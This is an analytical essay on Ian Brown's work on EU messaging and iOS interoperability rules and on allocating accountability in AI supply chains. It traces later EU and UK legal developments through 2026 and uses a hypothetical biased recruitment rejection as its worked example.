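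These are good answers to the fear that the law would ban or break encryption, but they do less to prevent false keys or to settle who is responsible when a stranger on another service harasses Jonas. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023), by Jenny Blessing and Ross Anderson at Cambridge, distinguishes exchanging messages from the many problems that remain once messages can cross between services, including moderation. Anderson disagreed with Brown here, though they had written *Database State* together and had long been on the same side about surveillance.

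The EFF also strongly supported interoperability, but called encrypted messaging "a tough place to start" and wanted the Commission to delay enforcement until the security questions were answered, even if that took years. Meta had announced in March 2019 that it would connect and encrypt three of its own messaging products, and it still had not finished. The EFF also wanted the Commission to exclude any service that scans messages on the user's phone or secretly adds a participant to a chat, because either would defeat encryption while leaving it formally in place. But it warned that dominant companies might use security as a pretext. Educated Guesswork's *End-to-End Encryption and Messaging Interoperability* was more optimistic than most about the technology, but also called some of the deadlines unreasonable.

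Brown was more confident about the timetable. OpenForum Europe's *Private Messaging Interoperability In The EU Digital Markets Act* introduces his 2022 paper with the expectation that users of open source apps such as Element should be able to send encrypted messages to friends on WhatsApp or iMessage by mid-2024.

### Interoperable messaging in 2026

The Commission never designated iMessage, and Meta did not open WhatsApp to users of other messaging services until 14 November 2025, 20 months after the first deadline. Element had shown a working connection to WhatsApp in February 2024, but the first two services to connect were BirdyChat and Haiket. Their users can exchange messages, pictures, voice messages and videos with WhatsApp users in Europe, according to MLex's *Meta opens up interoperability with WhatsApp to meet EU gatekeeper compliance* (2025).

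PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50K waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe* says an outside app can connect to WhatsApp's servers either directly or through a proxy server. Both methods must keep encryption equivalent to WhatsApp's. Brown was therefore right that companies could build such a connection, though it took much longer than the law allowed, as the EFF had predicted.

The effect on competition looks very small so far. BirdyChat had a waiting list of 50,000 people, while Digitec's *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* cites a German regulator's finding that 93% of Germans use WhatsApp. Digitec also reports that no major app has signed up, and that Signal and Threema have refused on privacy grounds. These refusals are a problem for Brown's argument. In 2022 he could reassure critics that private services were free to stay out, but those are the services someone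 like Maria is most likely to want.

Meta's terms may also have discouraged people. Writing for the developers of the open messaging standard XMPP in *Open Letter to Meta*, Meijer (2025) objected to the company's confidentiality agreements, proprietary interfaces and central control. Brown had hoped in 2022 that gatekeepers might adopt open standards, so that a small company could build one connection and use it everywhere, but the law let Meta offer its own interface instead.

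The interoperability duty has not been extended to social networks either, although Brown had wanted this from the beginning. The Commission decided against it in July 2026, citing little demand and too much complexity, according to EFF's *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up Behind Big Tech’s Gates* (2026).

### Apple and other companies' devices

Article 6(7) of the DMA covers vertical interoperability. If Apple lets its own watch or headphones use a feature of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, it must let other companies' devices use that feature too. The Commission opened proceedings on this in September 2024 and proposed detailed measures that December. The measures would let other companies' software run in the background on an iPhone and let their devices use services such as AirDrop and AirPlay. iOS would also share some data with those devices, such as the details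 of known Wi-Fi networks.

*Security, Privacy and the European Commission's Proposed iOS Interoperability Requirements* (Brown, 2025) assessed the risks of opening up the iPhone. The paper was commissioned by Meta, which had been required to open up WhatsApp but was now asking Apple to open up the iPhone, and stood to gain from a favourable finding. Brown disclosed the funding and said the conclusions were his own. He interviewed 15 experts from Meta, Google, free software projects, universities and campaign groups, but listed none from Apple and relied on Apple's public documents for the company's side of the argument.

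| Apple's objection | Brown's assessment |
|---|---|
| Other companies would get "unfettered access" to devices and personal data | Wrong. They would get at most what Apple's own devices get, and only with the user's consent |
| Criminals could use the new access to steal personal information | A real risk, but low to medium, and existing iOS controls can manage it. No outside code would have to run in the kernel, the most sensitive part of the system |
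| Users need to understand what a developer wants and why | Apple can show the same prompts for everyone's devices, but must not make its competitors' prompts more alarming |
| AirPlay would reveal data about people's homes | Correct, but the data is limited and devices in the home can already collect it |

Brown's strongest point, about equal treatment, is that when Apple gives its own watch access to a feature, it has already had to make that feature safe on the iPhone. But another manufacturer's watch may still be unsafe, because Apple has no technical control over what that watch does with a message or a location, as it has with its own. Brown accepted this, and relied on the GDPR and on EU cyber security rules that apply to connected devices from December 2027. Those laws deter and punish misuse, but they cannot retrieve leaked data.

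He also acknowledged the limits of consent. In one study of 312 people, 43% misunderstood the iPhone's app-tracking prompt, and nearly a quarter thought that agreeing would share their location. A rule that depends on informed choice is weaker if so many users misunderstand the question.

Brown largely sided with Apple on one measure. The Commission wanted iOS to share the list of Wi-Fi networks a user had joined, including each access point's permanent identifier. Anyone with that list can look up where the access points are and reconstruct part of the user's movements. A single entry might reveal a visit to an abortion clinic, a gay bar, a mosque or a domestic violence shelter. Brown thought Apple could justifiably limit what it shared, for example by leaving out networks the user was unlikely to join again, as long as the same limits applied to Apple's own devices. Applying the limits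 to Apple's devices would also protect iPhone users from a leak at Apple.

He generally preferred open standards, because outsiders can inspect them and small companies need to support only one. But a company can fix a protocol it controls without waiting for others to agree, and Brown's own evidence was mixed. For direct Wi-Fi links between devices, the Commission would let Apple choose between its private protocol and an industry standard called Wi-Fi Aware. Researchers had found flaws in both. Apple had fixed serious ones in its protocol, but a 2021 study's lead author told Brown that, as far as he knew, nobody had fixed those in Wi-Fi Aware.

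The Commission adopted binding decisions on Apple in March 2025, and Apple challenged them in the EU's General Court. In July 2026 the Commission applied the same duty to Google, in a decision on Android and AI assistants.

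## Responsibility in AI supply chains: the 2023 paper and what followed

While working on messaging, Brown also examined who should answer for harm from an AI system that several companies have helped to build. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) is intended for British policymakers and regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, published it in June 2023.

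An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that supply the data, models, software and services behind a working AI system. The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use. Organisations closer to a model's original development are upstream, and those closer to the people it affects are downstream.

The British government at the time relied on existing laws and sector regulators, which would mainly oversee companies offering AI products and services to customers. Brown agreed that these companies were best placed to assess risks that depend on context. A bank, for example, knows what a refused mortgage means for its customers. But if it bought its model from another company, it may not know what data went into the model and may be unable to correct an error. Brown wanted regulators to work out which organisation could best deal with each risk, and to make sure the others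 gave it the information it needed.

The money for the paper came from the research funder UKRI, the BRAID programme at the University of Edinburgh, and a research programme at Brown's former department, Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. UKRI supplied the initial hypotheses and specified the outputs. A disclaimer states that the findings are not the department's views. The acknowledgements credit Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute with "substantive contributions" but do not describe them.

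Brown conducted a rapid literature review. He searched academic databases by keyword, followed up leads from experts, and included preprints because the field was moving fast. He did not study any company's supply chain from the inside, and his examples are theoretical, so the framework is a reasoned proposal that nobody had yet tried out.

### Three kinds of supply chain

Brown took seven arrangements from Alex Engler and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, and sorted them into three groups. An API is an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data.

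| Kind of chain | Example | Who can find and fix a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | A bank trains a mortgage model on its own customers' data | The bank, if it keeps the staff who understand the system |
| Reached through an API | A shop's chatbot sends each question to another company's model | Mostly the developer, which controls the model and can block or monitor uses |
| Built or fine-tuned for a customer | A hospital trains a purchased diagnostic system further on its own scans | Both: the developer knows the original model, and the hospital knows its own data and patients |

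Real products often mix these arrangements. The bank may use open-source training software, and the shop may buy its chatbot from a firm that itself rents the model.

### Tracing a biased rejection

Brown proposed four principles for dividing responsibility: transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability through contracts. He uses a recruitment example to show how they fit together. A developer builds a foundation model, a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A software firm fine-tunes it through an API with its clients' data and sells the result as an online recruitment service. Employers use the service to help choose between applicants.

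Brown did not follow a particular applicant through this chain, but it is easy to add one. Suppose Leila applies for a job and the employer turns her down. The employer later notices that the service gives low scores to women who have taken time off to raise children. The fault could lie in at least three places:

- The foundation model may have learned from text on the web to associate career breaks with unreliability.
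- The software firm may have fine-tuned it on old hiring decisions by clients who rejected such women.
- The employer may have set the service to favour unbroken employment.

Transparency comes first, because without information nobody can tell these explanations apart. In Brown's example, the developer keeps an up-to-date datasheet describing the training data and its sources, and a model card describing the model and how it performs. The software firm and the employer can show these documents to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, or to the Information Commissioner if someone questions their use of personal data. The employer also has to be able to report the pattern to the software firm, and the software firm to the developer.

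Documents alone may not settle Leila's case, since a model card's good average results for women may obscure poor results for women with career breaks. Brown also cited researchers who considered a time-stamped copy of the system, as it was when the harm occurred, the most important aid to accountability. With such copies, an investigator could submit Leila's application with and without the career break to both the original and the fine-tuned model. If the scores differ only on the fine-tuned model, the software firm's data is the likely cause.

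A company that knows about a fault may not fix it. Brown cited David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, who interviewed 27 AI practitioners and found that they readily acknowledged harms but thought dealing with them was someone else's job. The employer has a reason to act, because equality law forbids it to discriminate. The foundation model's developer may have thousands of customers and lose nothing if one complains. A regulator could require employers to use only services whose developers have carried out risk assessments, so that careless developers lose sales. If it had the legal authority, it could instead put the duty on the developer, which could make its customers test their finished tools as a condition of access. In Britain the employer is easier to regulate, because the developer may well be abroad.

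Efficacy is about who can solve the problem. Only the developer can retrain a faulty foundation model, so Brown thought the developer should have to test it for bias, and that the software firm should have a similar duty for its own version. Neither company will be present when someone reads Leila's application, so the employer has to supervise how its staff use the scores. Brown found a precedent in *MacPherson v Buick*, a 1916 case in which New York's highest court held that a carmaker had to test the parts it bought. Neither the customer nor the local dealer could see how the factory made the car.

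Contracts then determine how the companies share the cost. Leila would probably claim against the employer. If the employer had to compensate her, its contract might let it recover some of the money from the software firm, which might have a claim against the developer. Contracts can also oblige each supplier to hand over documents and fix faults that customers report. These contracts help Leila less, because she has not signed any of them and still has to find out why the service scored her badly.

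### Why foundation models are harder

The developer of a recruitment tool knows it will affect people looking for work, but the developer of a foundation model may not know whether a customer is screening job applicants, writing advertisements or answering patients' questions, which makes harm harder to foresee. A different regulator may also oversee each of those uses. One error in the training data can reach every product built on the model, which could mean several hundred products, according to campaign groups that Brown quoted. This is also the best argument for upstream duties, because the developer could fix the error once instead of leaving partial fixes to hundreds of companies that cannot see the original data.

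Brown argued that responsibility should also depend on how a developer releases its model, and that a developer should bear more responsibility the more control it keeps. It can keep the model in-house, let selected researchers examine it, offer it through an API, let people download it, or publish the model, software and training data under an open-source licence. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests, limit how many a customer sends and watch for misuse. It also knows far more about the model than anyone outside. Once a developer has published everything, other companies can inspect and repair the model, but the developer can do little to stop them from misusing it.

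Applied crudely, this rule would reward a developer for giving up control. A company could publish a dangerous model and then point out that it had no way to supervise anyone using it. Brown quoted US Federal Trade Commission advice that partly addresses this problem, telling companies to consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage and ask whether they should offer the product at all. A developer has complete control until it publishes the model, so a regulator could reasonably hold it responsible for the decision to publish. Brown did not develop this into a rule, but he did say that regulation must address how companies release models.

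He was much more doubtful about legal limits on publishing open-source components, for three reasons. First, without an international agreement, which he thought unlikely, people would keep developing and sharing them in other countries, including the United States, where the constitution restricts government limits on publication. Second, much of the necessary knowledge was already public. Researchers at a pharmaceutical company had used a public database and software based on open-source tools to generate the structures of 40,000 highly toxic molecules in under six hours. Finally, limits would slow research, including research on preventing harm, especially outside the large companies that already dominated the field.

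Brown compared such limits with the attempts of the United States and its allies to control the spread of encryption in the 1980s and 1990s, which failed for similar reasons. He admitted the analogy was imperfect, because a large AI model takes far more resources to create than an encryption program. The difference matters because, if only a few companies can train the most capable models, a government can at least try to regulate those companies before they publish their models. Brown left open whether that would work. Once a model is published, the comparison is much closer, since anyone can copy the files.

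Some of Brown's evidence is specific to 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and Google had released Bard, without describing their design or training data, which Brown thought should alarm regulators. Meta's LLaMA had leaked that March, and an internal note apparently from Google warned that open-source models were catching up fast. He also cited researchers who had yet to see documented malicious use of generative models that had been public for some time, but that reassurance is now out of date. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) lists scams, manipulation and cyber attacks among the misuses of general-purpose models, and quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found the most capable models "among the least transparent".

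### How far along the chain can anyone see?

Brown's principles require companies to pass information to each other, but they often do not know who else is in the supply chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see. An organisation generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with, but little beyond that. For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software from a firm that has repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

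In Leila's case, the employer knows the software firm and may know which foundation model it uses, but is unlikely to know who labelled the training data. The developer knows the software firm but probably not the employer, and certainly not Leila. Assessing the risk of bias properly requires knowing both how the developer made the model and how the employer uses it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows both. The chain may also have changed by the time anyone examines it, because the developer has updated the model or the software firm has switched suppliers. Even if each company has tested its own part, the results may not hold for the combined system.

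This is a serious objection to relying on model cards, which describe one component and give little information about the connections between companies. Brown cited this research, and Singh commented on drafts of his paper. To address the problem, Brown proposed passing information along one step at a time, with customers reporting faults to their suppliers and developers telling customers when they changed or withdrew a model. He conceded that developers may struggle to keep track of users who download a model. For these cases he pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation, under which a company that has to erase published personal data must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it. He also suggested a government body that could collect information across sectors, as the Dutch data protection authority had begun to do for algorithms.

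A relay of this kind could work for Leila, since the employer can complain to the software firm without knowing who the developer is. But it fails if one company in the middle ignores the message or has gone out of business. Cobbe and colleagues suggest checks on customers' identity and purposes, like those banks carry out, but these let a company see only a step or two further along the chain. Neither measure is a complete solution.

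Large providers typically offer their AI services on take-it-or-leave-it standard terms, which let the provider change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim responsibility for the results of its use. If the recruitment software firm has twelve employees, it cannot insist on seeing the training data. Brown accepted that small firms would have little power to negotiate, and suggested that regulators publish guidance on AI contracts, as Japan had done. Guidance may tell the firm what to ask for, but the provider can still refuse. He also proposed that the law require documentation from companies putting AI models and services on the British market. This proposal is much stronger because the firm would not have to bargain for the documentation. Microsoft had argued that regulating foundation models would hurt small businesses, but Brown noted that the European Digital SME Alliance disagreed.

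### What the law now requires

The EU has gone furthest towards legal duties of this kind. Since August 2025, Article 53 of its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models) to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers are exempt from both duties for models under a free and open-source licence if they publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and information about the model's design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. Brown had reported a similar proposal from Mozilla, which wanted to exempt non-commercial open-source models if downstream companies could get the information they needed.

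Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, such as a tool for selecting job applicants, takes on the duties of that system's provider. It must also have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Cobbe and colleagues had criticised the Act's first draft because it could make a downstream company responsible for training it had never controlled and leave the original developer with no duties. The final law partly addresses this criticism by giving model developers their own duties, but the company that adapts the system still has the heavier ones.

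An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for recruitment tools will apply from December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products, such as toys, from August 2028. A recruitment firm in the EU can already obtain documents about the foundation model it uses, but it does not yet have to meet the Act's standards for the tool it builds.

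Applicants who want compensation have gained less. Brown had described the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

EU lawmakers were already considering rules for general-purpose models when Brown published his paper in June 2023. The Council had proposed separate treatment for these models in 2022, and the European Parliament had proposed detailed duties in May 2023.

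The UK still has no general AI law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sets out the case for one that covers "the entire AI supply chain" and is enforced by a single regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). But the government's reply to the committee in November emphasised the role of existing regulators, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, then indicated that international agreement should come before an AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*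 (2026) reports that he hopes for a G20 agreement in November 2027 and has set no timetable for a bill.

Lawyers disagree about how much Leila needs a new law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, concluded in July 2026 that existing English rules on contract, negligence and product liability can largely deal with harm from AI, as reported in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The full report of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists uncertain liability and the difficulty of finding the cause of a harm among the problems with existing protections. Both could be right, since the law may give someone a good claim that she cannot prove because the evidence is on a developer's server.

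A developer's location also matters, as Brown warned. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government has proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies worldwide and test their systems. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British regulation. Other gaps include liability and redress, incident reporting, and safeguards for "irreversible release", which Brown's rule about control had left unresolved.

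Brown also wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to be able to set ex ante rules for AI services if a few companies came to dominate them. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave it such powers from January 2025 over companies it designates as having strategic market status. Ministers had already introduced the bill two months before Brown's paper appeared. The authority made its first designation, of Google's search service, in October 2025. The designation covered the AI-written summaries in search results but not Google's separate AI assistant, Gemini.

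### Later research

In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of an AI supply chain further upstream. They cite Brown when they argue that checks on AI supply chains should build on those in other industries, and they want the checks to cover mining, data labelling and the energy used in training. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, an estimated 40,000 children work in cobalt mining. Brown had touched on such problems, describing how illegally mined Brazilian gold may have ended up in phones and games consoles even though the technology companies had codes of conduct for their suppliers.

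Percy and d'Avila Garcez revised their own 2021 account of AI accountability, which had centred on the team building an application. They now divide responsibility among model developers, application developers and users. They cite Cobbe, Veale and Singh for the supply chain approach and do not cite Brown. They put more weight than he did on monitoring systems after deployment, because systems that do well in tests can behave unpredictably in use. In the recruitment example, this would mean comparing rejection rates every month without waiting for someone like Leila to complain. They also want users to be held responsible for deliberate misuse, such as a recruiter who gets the service to guess applicants' political views.

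They rely more than Brown on auditors, insurers and purchasing standards, which can adapt faster than legislation. But they concede that dominant companies may capture such arrangements, and that risks to fundamental rights may need formal regulation. Their most useful challenge to his framework concerns human oversight, which he assigned mainly to the deployer. They argue that a person who has to check a stream of fluent, plausible AI output will miss errors, and may take the blame without having had any real chance to intervene. If Leila's employer gives one recruiter an afternoon to review 2,000 scored applications, the recruiter is nominally in charge of the decision but has too little time to check the scores properly.
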